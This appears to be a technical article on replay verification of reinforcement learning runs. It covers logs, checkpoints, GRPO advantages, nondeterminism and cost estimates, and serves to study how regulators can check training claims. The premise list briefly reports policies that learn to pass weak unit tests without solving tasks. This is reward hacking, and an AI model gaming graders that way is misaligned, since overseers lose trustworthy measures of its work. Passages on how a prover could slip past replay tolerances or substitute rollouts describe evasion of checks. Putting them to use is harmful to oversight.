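# Replay verification of reinforcement learning and agent training

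## Replaying a training run, and why reinforcement learning complicates it

Replay verification checks a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer declares the starting weights, data, code and settings. Another party then reruns parts of the training from that declaration and compares the resulting weights with those the developer reported. The method was developed mainly for supervised training, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of examples. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such a run generates its own training data, which changes what a replay has to repeat.

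Much of the interest in replay comes from regulation. Rules for the most capable models increasingly take effect above a threshold of training compute, and regulators have to rely on developers' own reports, as Peigné, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues call a use of computing power "declared" when its owner reports it, and they treat the search for undeclared uses as a separate task. Replay can test only declared runs.

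### A declared pretraining run

The prover is the party that ran the training and makes claims about it. The verifier checks those claims. A company and its regulator might fill these roles, or two states that have signed an agreement.

Pretraining is the simplest case. In this long first stage a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. The training software, or trainer, works in steps. At each step it takes a batch of text, computes the direction in which every weight should move to improve the predictions (the gradient), and passes this to an optimizer, which makes the change. Common optimizers keep running averages of earlier gradients, so the change depends on that stored state as well as on the current batch. One step is then a function:

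next weights = U(weights, optimizer state, batch, randomness)

U is the update program with all its settings, and the randomness covers any random choices inside the step. U also returns the next optimizer state, which is needed to replay the following step correctly.

In pretraining, the prover can assemble the text, shuffle it and split it into batches before the first step, so the contents of every batch are fixed and don't depend on how the weights change during training.

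To make such a run checkable, the prover can commit to the data order, the code and the settings before training by publishing a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone holding the data can recompute and that changes if a single bit of the data changes. Publishing it fixes the data at that date without revealing them. During training, the prover saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state, and commits to those too. Afterwards, the verifier picks at random a segment between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the prover hands over the earlier checkpoint and the batches. The verifier confirms that these match the hashes, runs U through the segment and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Rounding on graphics processors can vary slightly between executions, so the verifier either allows a small tolerance or requires software that makes the computation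 bitwise reproducible, meaning that every bit of the output is the same under the same recorded conditions.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the training did, so verifiers replay only a sample of the steps. Sampling catches widespread cheating but mostly misses rare cheating. If the verifier replays each step with a probability of 1 percent, a prover who falsified 500 steps escapes detection about 0.7 percent of the time. The chance of escape rises to 37 percent with 100 falsified steps and 99 percent with one.

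Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a working system along these lines. It treats each step as a function of weights, optimizer state and batch, and links each record to the previous one with a hash chain. It also fingerprints the weights at every step, which takes little compute and reveals tampering between steps without a replay. They tested it only on pretraining runs, using language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1 percent of steps replayed, the system caught data substitution with near certainty at the rates that matter for poisoning a model, and it increased training time by at most 19 percent in runs spread over several processors.

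### Early replay proposals

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed segment replay mainly to settle who owns a model. The owner keeps a checkpoint every k steps, the indices of the examples in each batch, a signature of those examples, and the training settings. A thief who has only the final weights lacks these records. The verifier recomputes the k steps after a checkpoint and accepts if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the next checkpoint. To reduce the work, it checks only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because a forger who splices two runs together creates a large change where they meet.

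Their experiments with image classifiers show why the segments must be short. On CIFAR-10, replaying one step at a time gave an error of 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying the entire run from its start gave 0.955, even with the same initial weights and batch order. The scheme assumes a fixed dataset, since the batch record is a list of indices into it. The body of the paper does not discuss reinforcement learning.

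*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the idea to governments that want to check whether large training runs follow their rules. The firmware of AI chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in memory, and the prover would later have to produce a training transcript (settings, data and checkpoints) that accounts for each logged hash. The two parties would replay sampled segments on a cluster they both trust, with no outside connection so that the data stay confidential.

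Shavit treats reinforcement learning as something to regulate, and lists the fraction of training steps that use it among the properties a verifier might want to know. But reinforcement learning complicates the defence against forged transcripts. In that defence, the prover commits to its training batches at the start, before it knows what weights the run will produce, so it cannot tailor the batches to reach a particular set of weights. Shavit writes that it is "not obvious" how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where nobody can know the data ahead of time.

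Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned that defence into a procedure. The prover hashes every example, then hashes the results together with a short random number to produce the seed for both the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example reshuffles the entire order, so a forger cannot substitute a different dataset undetected and keep the same checkpoints. The procedure supports what they call uniqueness (no other feasible declaration leads to the same weights), while replay supports faithfulness (the declared inputs do lead to those weights). Their experiments mainly used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 8.8 billion tokens of text. They also added a test of whether each checkpoint has briefly memorised the data that came just before it. Excluding replay, the new tests used about 1.3 percent of the original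 training compute.

They say the protocol "does not apply" to reinforcement learning, because the data is unknown in advance. They offer an extension for a prover who receives datasets one after another and draws a fresh seed from each to randomize its order. Treating each new set of model attempts as such a dataset would violate the defence's assumption that the prover chose the data without knowing the weights that would be trained on it, since in reinforcement learning those weights generate the data. Where the trainer sums one gradient over the whole set, the order also makes no difference beyond rounding, so randomizing it does not constrain the prover. Baker and colleagues also find a randomized data order incompatible with data that the model generates as it trains. They suggest that the verifier might instead check that the prover did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack.

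These methods have critics even for supervised training. *Verde* (2025), a later scheme for checking outsourced machine learning, describes them as narrow in scope and lacking rigorous security guarantees, and cites practical attacks. Policy work has also relied on the supervised case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds on pretraining compute as a stand-in for the restrictions that states might actually want.

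### One reinforcement learning update

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining, as part of post-training. The model's weights at a given moment define its policy, which is how probable each next token is after any given text. Each exact set of weights is a policy version. The unit of data is the rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, with the tokens the model generated and any tool outputs it received. Rollouts come from an inference engine, software for fast generation that is usually separate from the trainer. The environment is everything outside the model that responds to its actions, such as tools, simulators, websites and people. The grader is the program, model or person that assigns each rollout a numerical reward.

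U keeps its form in all this. Baker and colleagues write the weight update as a simple function of current and past gradients, and note that the same form covers the optimizers inside PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. What changes is that the batch acquires a history of its own:

batch = G(policy version, prompts, sampling randomness, environment, grader)

When a reasoning model is learning mathematics, the inference engine loads a version of the policy, say version 400, and reads a problem. It computes a probability for every possible next token, uses a random number to draw one, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model finishes its answer or reaches the length limit. It does this eight times for the same problem with different random numbers. The grader compares each final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

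The trainer now has to decide which attempts to encourage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, it measures each rollout against the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight rewards. The trainer makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. After the trainer has done this for all the problems in the batch, the updated weights are policy version 401, which the inference engine loads for the next round.

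Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader had accepted one more answer, the values would be +1.29 and −0.77. Changing one reward therefore changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation would get +1.62 and −0.54 from the original rewards, so the declaration has to specify the divisor. If all eight rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. In the experiments of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which also sample eight responses per prompt, such a group gets zero advantages. The trainer skips the step when this happens to every group in the batch, and a replay has to skip the same steps.

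A coding agent goes through the same loop with more parts. The task might be to repair a fault in a software repository. The environment opens a sandbox, an isolated computer with a copy of the repository on it. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output is added to the text the model reads before writing the next command. After perhaps dozens of these exchanges, the model stops and the grader runs a set of tests. The trainer computes advantages as before, and normally adjusts the probabilities only of tokens the model wrote. If the sandbox prints one line differently during the replay, such as a timestamp or the order of files in a listing, the model reads different text from then on and may write different commands.

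*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes the kind of bookkeeping a replay would need. The software runs every repository attempt in a fresh copy of a snapshot, blocks a task from running in any environment other than the recorded one, and stores each attempt under its own hash. It derives the reward from the graders' verdicts instead of storing it, so a replay would need both the verdicts and the rule for combining them.

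When a training batch is itself generated during the run, "replay" can mean several things. Update replay recomputes a weight update from logged rollouts and rewards. For example, the *optimizer batch replay* mode of the training program retrain restores a captured batch and random state, performs exactly one optimizer update, and never samples from the model or touches the environment. A run can pass update replay at every step while the verifier knows nothing about where the rollouts came from. Regeneration runs the committed policy version again to reproduce the rollouts. A scoring check is weaker, and feeds the logged tokens through the committed policy version to see whether it could plausibly have sampled them.

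### The case that post-training is harder to verify

Remarks in the early papers can be developed into an argument that a verifier who replays sampled updates learns less about a reinforcement learning run than about a pretraining run, unless the verifier does extra work on each thing the batch depends on.

1. The batch depends on a policy version that does not exist until the run reaches it. The prover cannot commit to the rollouts before training, and the verifier loses its simplest guard against data made to order. This premise is about trust.
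2. The batch depends on an inference engine. This engine and the trainer usually assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes the gap as large. A verifier with a perfect copy of the trainer still cannot regenerate the rollouts. The problem here is reproducibility.
3. The batch depends on random draws, one for each token. Repeating them takes the recorded random numbers and the engine's exact way of using them, which is again reproducibility. But a prover who picks the random numbers freely can also generate a hundred attempts and log the eight that suit it. Each of the eight would pass as a genuine sample, so this dependency raises a question of trust as well.
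4. The batch depends on the environment. Rebuilding a sandbox around a frozen repository is a reproducibility problem. A live website or a human respondent may never give the same answer again, and the verifier then has to trust somebody's record of it. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that if the outside source signs each answer, a prover can convince a verifier that it computed correctly from those answers without revealing confidential data. The verifier must still trust the source that signs.
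5. The batch depends on the grader, and heavily: one run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) made an estimated 199,662 calls to a program checker. Getting the same verdict twice is a matter of reproducibility. Whether the verdict means what the prover claims is a matter of trust, since a policy can learn to pass weak unit tests without solving the task. The experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) start from checkpoints at which about a quarter of the training rollouts do exactly that, and a flawless replay would reproduce their rewards.

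The batch also depends on the prompts, but they add little difficulty. The prover can list them and commit to them in advance, as it can with pretraining text, unless the run selects prompts according to the model's progress.

The obstacles to reproducibility are engineering problems, and engineers have made progress on them. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning project that fixed its random seeds but still could not guarantee bitwise reproducibility, because strict determinism would have made training an estimated three to five times slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers working with the slime project, which makes reinforcement learning software, have achieved fully reproducible training.

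Determinism does much less to support the trust premises. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a ledger that hashes every environment transition and optimizer update of a reinforcement learning run. Exact replay from this ledger establishes that the record can be regenerated and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. Cryptographic proofs of training, which let a verifier check an update without re-executing it, have a similar limit. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) defines them, they prove that the prover executed each step on the committed data and weights, but not how the data was generated.

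Reinforcement learning does have one advantage for verification that is missing from this argument. A pretraining document can come from anywhere, so a verifier has little basis for saying it doesn't belong in the run. A rollout is supposed to have been sampled from a particular policy version, and a verifier who has that version can check this token by token. How well this makes up for the loss of advance commitment depends on how much a prover can steer the run using only rollouts that the policy could plausibly have sampled.

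### A running example

Costs are easier to compare on a single run. The run below is hypothetical, and its model is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion |
| Updates | 1,000 |
| Prompts per update | 128 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 |
| Tokens per rollout | 16,384 |
| Rollouts per update | 1,024 |
| Tokens per update | about 16.8 million |
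| Rollouts in the whole run | 1,024,000 |
| Tokens in the whole run | about 16.8 billion |

The example assumes that every rollout runs to its full length, which real ones do not, and that each rollout feeds exactly one update. For a coding agent, the 16,384 tokens include tool output. At two bytes per parameter, one policy version takes up 200 gigabytes. A small research run in *The Temporal Residual* (2026) made 200 updates, each with 32 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 51,200 rollouts, a twentieth of the number in the example. A verifier who sampled 1 percent of the updates in the example would replay ten updates, covering 10,240 rollouts and about 168 million tokens.

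## Replaying the weight updates from logged rollouts

In update replay, the verifier treats the logged rollouts and their scores as a fixed dataset. It can therefore check an update the same way it checks a pretraining step, except that each record has more fields.

Update replay skips the slowest part of the run because it doesn't generate rollouts. Rollout generation takes up most of the elapsed time in reinforcement learning, as RadixArk notes in *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on its training software.

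### What the log has to hold

The log must record token IDs (the integers that the model reads and writes), not just text, because the same string can split into tokens in several ways. For example, a model may sample "un" and then "likely", while the tokenizer encodes "unlikely" as a single token. A trainer working from the text would then compute the probability of a token that the model never sampled.

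This problem is worse for agents, because the software that passes messages between a model and its tools usually stores each reply as text and rebuilds the whole conversation before every turn. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal. They note that rebuilding the conversation can split words into different tokens, delete earlier reasoning, or change the spacing inside a tool call. Their software therefore keeps the sampled token IDs and tokenizes only the new text at each turn. In a check of 1,402 samples from a production run, every token that contributed to the gradient matched the one the model had sampled.

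Miles keeps similar records, but users can loosen its rule for deciding whether two messages are the same. The loosest setting ignores tool calls when comparing messages, so the trainer can end up with a history containing a call that the agent never made. Replaying the updates would exactly reproduce the training on that false history.

The log needs to include a loss mask with the tokens to mark which ones the model wrote. Without the mask, the verifier would also train on tool output.

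It also needs the sampler's log-probabilities, which record how likely the inference engine considered each token when it drew it. The trainer rarely holds exactly the policy that generated the data, partly because the weights have moved on and partly because the two programs compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Many trainers correct for this with a ratio for each token:

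r = exp(log p_trainer − log p_sampler)

If the engine drew a token with probability 0.20 and the trainer now gives it 0.25, the trainer multiplies that token's contribution to the update by r = 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. Miles can cap r, by default at 2, or discard any token whose r exceeds the cap. A verifier needs the correct log-probabilities to reproduce the update.

Yang and colleagues' trainer instead recomputes the old probabilities with the policy version that generated the rollouts, and keeps the sampler's probabilities only for diagnosis. To replay one of its updates, a verifier also needs that version's weights or a log of the recomputed probabilities.

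Rewards must stay grouped by prompt if the run uses GRPO, because each advantage depends on the whole group. The terminal agent's training has no groups, since the model makes one attempt per task. Instead, a second network of the same size, called a critic, predicts the final score from each point in the rollout, and the advantage is the actual score minus the prediction. Training also updates the critic at every step, so a full replay needs the critic's weights and optimizer state, which roughly doubles the stored state. If the prover logs only the critic's predictions, the verifier can still replay the main model's update but does not check the critic's training.

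The log must also list which rollouts entered the batch, and in what order. Yang and colleagues start more rollouts than they need and keep the first 512 to finish. A verifier cannot work out afterwards which ones those were. Miles discards a group of rollouts if its generation was aborted, if a filter rejects it, or if the weights that generated it are too old. The order matters less, but it can change the rounding when the trainer adds up gradients.

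*LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models trained on competitive games, numerically audits 1,400 logged updates, but the original records for an earlier set of runs are missing. Unless they are found, nobody can establish which examples the trainer used in those runs, in what order, or how many steps it completed. The configuration file requested ten steps, but the trainer may not have completed all of them.

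The optimizer state and the random-number states are inputs to U, so the verifier needs both. The ledger in *Auditability Is Not One Property* certifies neither. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, has fuller checkpoints, which include the Adam optimizer's running averages and step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the CPU and GPU random-number states, and the position in the dataset.

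For many large models, the log must also record which experts processed each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. In the terminal agent's model, the router chooses 8 of 256 experts at each of 48 layers. A tiny numerical difference between the inference engine and the trainer can change the choice. RadixArk gives the example of a token that went to experts 2 and 7 during generation and to experts 2 and 8 during training. The update then changes expert 8, which wasn't used to generate the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged.

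Developers deal with this by recording which experts were used during generation and making the trainer reuse them, a technique introduced in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). The router still computes how much weight each recorded expert gets, so it continues to learn. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that packs these records into the same batch as the token IDs and masks. *Router Drift Control* (2026) compares the gradients under recorded routing with those under the trainer's own routing and derives a bias between them. If the original trainer used recorded routing, a verifier without the records would therefore compute a different update. RadixArk trained a 744-billion-parameter model without recorded routing, so a replay of that run would let the trainer choose the experts again.

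### Rollouts that span several policy versions

If generation and training take turns, the whole system waits for the slowest rollout in each batch. Asynchronous training avoids this wait because the inference engines keep generating while the trainer works on the rollouts that have finished. In Miles, the engines pause only to load new weights. By default, a request in progress at that point rolls back and then resumes under the new weights, so a long coding attempt can begin under one policy version and end under another.

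Suppose version 400 generated the first 6,000 tokens of a rollout, version 401 the next 5,000 and version 402 the rest. By the time the trainer collects the rollout, it holds version 404. The log must contain three segments, each with a start, an end and a hash of the policy version. To recompute version 405, the verifier loads the weights and optimizer state of version 404 and supplies the tokens, masks, log-probabilities and advantages. It does not need versions 400 to 402, because the correction uses only their log-probabilities, which are already in the log.

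Asynchronous training therefore adds labels to the log, but the updates can still be replayed. The verifier can use the labels to check a declared limit on stale data. Miles measures staleness from the oldest version anywhere in a group, which gives 4 in this example, so a run with a limit of 3 should have dropped the group. Regeneration and scoring checks depend on the labels much more, because the verifier has to run the version that generated each segment.

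Mixed rollouts would cause more trouble for a trainer that recomputes the old probabilities, because both the trainer and the verifier would have to run each segment through a different set of old weights. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by finishing all generation before they load new weights. No request spans two versions, and every batch is exactly one version behind.

### Storage and compute in the running example

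In the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter run, each token ID takes four bytes and each log-probability another four. An update uses 16.8 million tokens, so these take 134 megabytes per update and 134 gigabytes for the whole run. The mask adds one bit per token, and the rewards, version labels and random-number states add very little.

A checkpoint is ten times the size of the log of all 1,000 updates. In Miles, Adam's state takes 12 bytes per parameter, for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages. The weights used for computation take another two bytes per parameter, which brings one checkpoint to 14 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes.

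The dense model in the example has no routing to record, but a mixture-of-experts model with 60 layers and 8 experts per token makes 480 routing choices for every token. One byte is enough to identify one of up to 256 experts, but Miles and the terminal agent's software both use four, which comes to 1,920 bytes per token for such a model.

| Logged item | Bytes per token | Per update | Whole run |
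|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs and log-probabilities | 8 | 134 MB | 134 GB |
| Routing, one byte per choice | 480 | 8 GB | 8 TB |
| Routing, four bytes per choice | 1,920 | 32 GB | 32 TB |

Checkpoints can take up most of the storage. A prover who saved one after every update would need 1.4 petabytes. Saving one every 20 updates reduces this to 70 terabytes, but the verifier then has to replay 20 updates, or 2 percent of the run, before it can compare its full weights with a saved checkpoint.

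Successive reinforcement learning steps change only a small fraction of a model's bytes, so the Miles software can save space by storing each policy version as a set of changes to the one before. This would help a verifier who wants to regenerate or score old rollouts. The method does not cover the optimizer state, which a verifier also needs to replay the weight updates.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10^19 operations per update. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would need about seven hours per update. Replaying ten sampled updates would take about 70 processor-hours, spread over enough processors to hold the 1.4 terabytes of state.

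### A one-step replay that did not match

retrain's *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay* documents a small working case. The program captures a batch after it has normalized and clipped the advantages, immediately before the optimizer runs. It saves the tokens, the old log-probabilities, the advantages and the random-number states, and it pins the files and the starting weights with hashes. The replay refuses to start if any of these differ, or if the settings differ in a way the user has not declared. Because the capture comes after the advantage calculation, a verifier who wanted to check the step from rewards to advantages would need the rewards as well.

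The developers tested this on a single GPU, training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The replay had the same inputs and loss as the original update but produced different weights. The difference between the two updates was 8.2 to 8.4 percent of the size of the update. A second replay with the same inputs differed by about as much. The developers attribute this to numerical nondeterminism in the GPU's software, and they do not claim bitwise reproducible updates.

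If a verifier accepts any result within 9 percent, and each replay starts from the weights the prover reported, a dishonest prover could push every update in a chosen direction by 8 percent of its size. Over 1,000 updates, this would add up to about 80 full updates' worth of undeclared training. Honest rounding errors would tend to cancel because they don't consistently point in the same direction. retrain advises users to fix the tolerance before running the comparison, which prevents them from loosening it afterward to excuse a mismatch but does not make it smaller.

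### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The underlying problem is that computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of threads, and different models of processor split them differently.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical weights from three types of Nvidia processor. They computed in 64-bit precision and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences. But when a value lies very close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, one processor may round it up and another down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as before, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

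The rounding log for their largest model, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, took 18 to 22 megabytes per step. Each step covered only 512 tokens, which works out to at least 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the running example would need about 590 gigabytes of rounding decisions per update, over 4,000 times the size of its rollout log. A larger model would need more per token. The auditor used only about 20 of the logged decisions in each GPT-2 step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

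The log also gives the trainer some freedom. A trainer that knows which processor the auditor will use can find the n places where its decision matters and choose among 2^n possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this freedom to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because all of those models come from the declared data and settings. They leave what a trainer could achieve this way to future work.

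*Verde* needs no rounding log because its RepOps library always adds up the terms of each entry in a matrix product in the same order, while computing different entries in parallel. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 percent longer than with standard software on an A100 processor and 374 percent longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model took 126 percent longer on an A100. The library supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single processor, while large reinforcement learning runs use lower precision and many processors. Srivastava and colleagues likewise left distributed training to future work.

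Exact repeatability also means that disputes take little computation to settle. In *Verde*, two providers run the same training job. If their final weights differ, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they diverged, then hashes within that step to find the first operation whose results differ. A referee recomputes only that operation. For reinforcement learning, both providers would have to train from the same rollout log or generate identical rollouts.

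*OVIG* (2026) allows for small differences between honest replays on different hardware. Its verifiers rerun the updates between two committed states, keeping everything the same except the device. *ReplayAudit* tested sampled replay on adapter training for a 7-billion-parameter model, using supervised examples. Training took 363 seconds. The verifier took about 145 seconds to replay 34 steps, including repeats and loading the model and checkpoints, so fixed overhead can offset much of the time saved on a short run.

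Some evidence that updates can be replayed exactly comes from reinforcement learning itself. RadixArk's software for image and video models has a deterministic mode that makes the trainer's computations repeatable on the same hardware. For some models, its nightly tests run the reinforcement learning recipe and require every recorded metric to match a stored result bit for bit. The mode works only with certain models and attention software, but where it works, a verifier with the same type of machine could require an exact match instead of choosing a tolerance.

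### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma avoid storing checkpoints by replaying sampled steps during training. At each step, a recording program on the prover's machine commits to the weights, optimizer state and batch, and then to the new weights and optimizer state. After both commitments, it uses a hash of those records to decide whether to replay the step. Because the trainer cannot know in advance which steps the program will check, it cannot behave honestly on only those steps. The previous optimizer state must be kept only until the program has decided. Anyone can later check the signed chain of records on an ordinary processor.

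The program makes a fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random directions and hashing the product. If the narrow matrix has l columns, an edit to one row of the weights can go undetected only if it changes at least l + 1 entries in that row. When the program replays a step, it compares the fingerprint, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

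Substituted training data would normally alter the optimizer state, which a replay would reveal. Direct edits to the weights are harder to rule out. Suppose a forger changed a million weights of a 2-billion-parameter model without changing the fingerprint. The program would have a 1 percent chance of replaying the step and then a 0.05 percent chance of picking an altered weight, so it would catch the edit about five times in a million. Such edits appear difficult to make in practice. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search for harmful changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would evade the fingerprint, and the fingerprint exposed every result they report.

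In the two-processor runs, training took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory. These figures are for a version that protects the recording program by obfuscating its code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is a large company or a state. They also describe a version that would prove cryptographically that the recording program ran correctly.

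Much of the design should carry over to reinforcement learning. Liu and Sharma say it applies to any closed update function, one that depends only on its declared inputs. A reinforcement learning update meets this condition if the batch includes the log-probabilities, masks, rewards and any routing records. The commitment to the batch then has to cover all of these. The system limits the size of the update program to stop a trainer from hiding training data in the code, and rewards left outside the commitment would give the trainer another way to introduce undeclared data.

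A verifier can query the system to check whether a given passage of text was in the training data. In reinforcement learning, these queries could help show that a benchmark's problems were absent from the prompts. They would reveal little about the rollouts, which are new text with no published corpus to compare against.

Scale is a bigger uncertainty. In RadixArk's 744-billion-parameter run, the optimizer state was about 279 gigabytes for each of the 32 training processors. It did not fit in their memory, so the software kept it on disk and loaded it piece by piece during each update. A recording program would have to preserve the old state while the trainer wrote the new one. Measurements on two processors with small dense models give little idea of the overhead this would add.

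### Where the inputs came from

A matching update replay shows that running the declared program on the logged inputs produces the reported weights. For the steps it covers, and within its tolerance, it rules out a hidden extra batch, an undeclared learning rate or a secret term in the training objective.

Replaying the weight updates does not establish where the inputs came from. Suppose the prover replaced some rollouts with text from another model, gave them high rewards and then ran the trainer. The log would accurately record what the trainer read, and the replay would match bit for bit. The same would happen if the rollouts were genuine but someone had changed the rewards before training. Similarly, when Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard records an evaluation that uses an environment, it attests to the inputs and outputs but does not verify the scoring. A verifier has to run version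 400 to find out whether it generated the tokens that the log attributes to it.

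## Generating the same rollouts again, bit for bit

To regenerate rollouts, a verifier loads the policy version named in the log and runs it on the same prompts. If the new rollouts match the log exactly, the declared weights and sampling settings do produce the logged text.

Rerunning a language model can produce different output even if the prover was honest, which is a common objection to replay verification. The differences come from deliberate randomness, rounding that changes with the conditions, and timing differences inside the processor. A good record can account for all of these except the timing differences. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) argue in *EigenAI* that verification by re-execution is impossible without reproducibility, and they describe a system that reproduces a model's output exactly on one fixed type of GPU.

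### Why two runs differ

Most of the variation users notice arises because the engine deliberately draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. The random numbers come from a generator that always gives the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed, so a verifier with the seed can repeat the draws. The draws must not depend on which other requests are running, so SGLang, a widely used inference engine, hashes a seed supplied with each request to produce that request's random noise, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42*.

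Seeded rollouts can change even in SGLang's deterministic mode. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) found that they changed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used a different sampling method, but stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature alone. A log therefore needs to include the sampling method as well as the seed, and the engine may have to refuse requests that use another method.

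At temperature zero the engine always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

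The cause is the same rounding that disturbs update replay. Suppose that a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

The exact sum is 1008. Processors keep more digits than this, but a language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and the order of the additions affects the last digits.

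The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the kernel, the small program it runs for one operation such as multiplying two matrices. When an engine processes many requests together, each core can compute whole sums. With only a few requests, that would leave most cores idle, so a kernel may split each long sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The batch size therefore affects the order of addition and hence the rounding, and on a busy server the batch size changes constantly.

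The way the engine divides up a request can also change the output. Engines read a prompt in one parallel pass (prefill), then write the answer one token at a time (decoding). Xin and colleagues note that an engine groups the additions differently when it reads 100 tokens and decodes 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test that batched prompts of different lengths cut from the same text. Fifty trials gave up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

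The arithmetic is still deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Running the whole batch again in the same form gives the same result.

Atomic operations cause results to vary from run to run. In an atomic addition, many cores add their results to the same place in memory in the order they finish, which depends on details such as memory traffic and heat. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass, which computes the next-token probabilities, usually contains no atomic additions. They are more common in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, so in this respect rollouts are easier to repeat than weight updates. Developers can also remove atomic additions from the backward pass. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes giving each core its own buffer during the backward pass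 of attention and then adding the buffers in a fixed order.

### One changed token

A rounding difference rarely changes the token that the engine picks. An engine can pick a token by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, and choosing the token whose segment contains a random number. If rounding moves the boundary between two tokens by 0.0001, the choice changes only when the random number falls between the old and new boundaries, which happens on average once in 10,000 draws.

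But a single changed token is enough to end the match, because the model generates each later token from the ones before it. Gond and colleagues generated 512-token answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one request at a time and then in batches of varying size. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of tokens in common.

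If each token independently has a probability p of changing, a rollout of n tokens survives intact with probability (1 − p)^n. For the rollouts of 16,384 tokens in the running example:

| Chance that a token changes | Rollouts that diverge | Diverging rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 81% | about 825 of 1,024 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.6% | about 17 of 1,024 |

These rates are illustrative, but measurements by Gond and colleagues suggest they are realistic. Their system compares tokens from ordinary batched generation with a recomputation in a fixed order, and rolls back whenever it finds a mismatch. Dividing rollbacks by tokens gives roughly 1 change in 9,000 tokens for chat prompts, 4 in 1,000 for long scientific documents, and 2 in a million for one synthetic workload.

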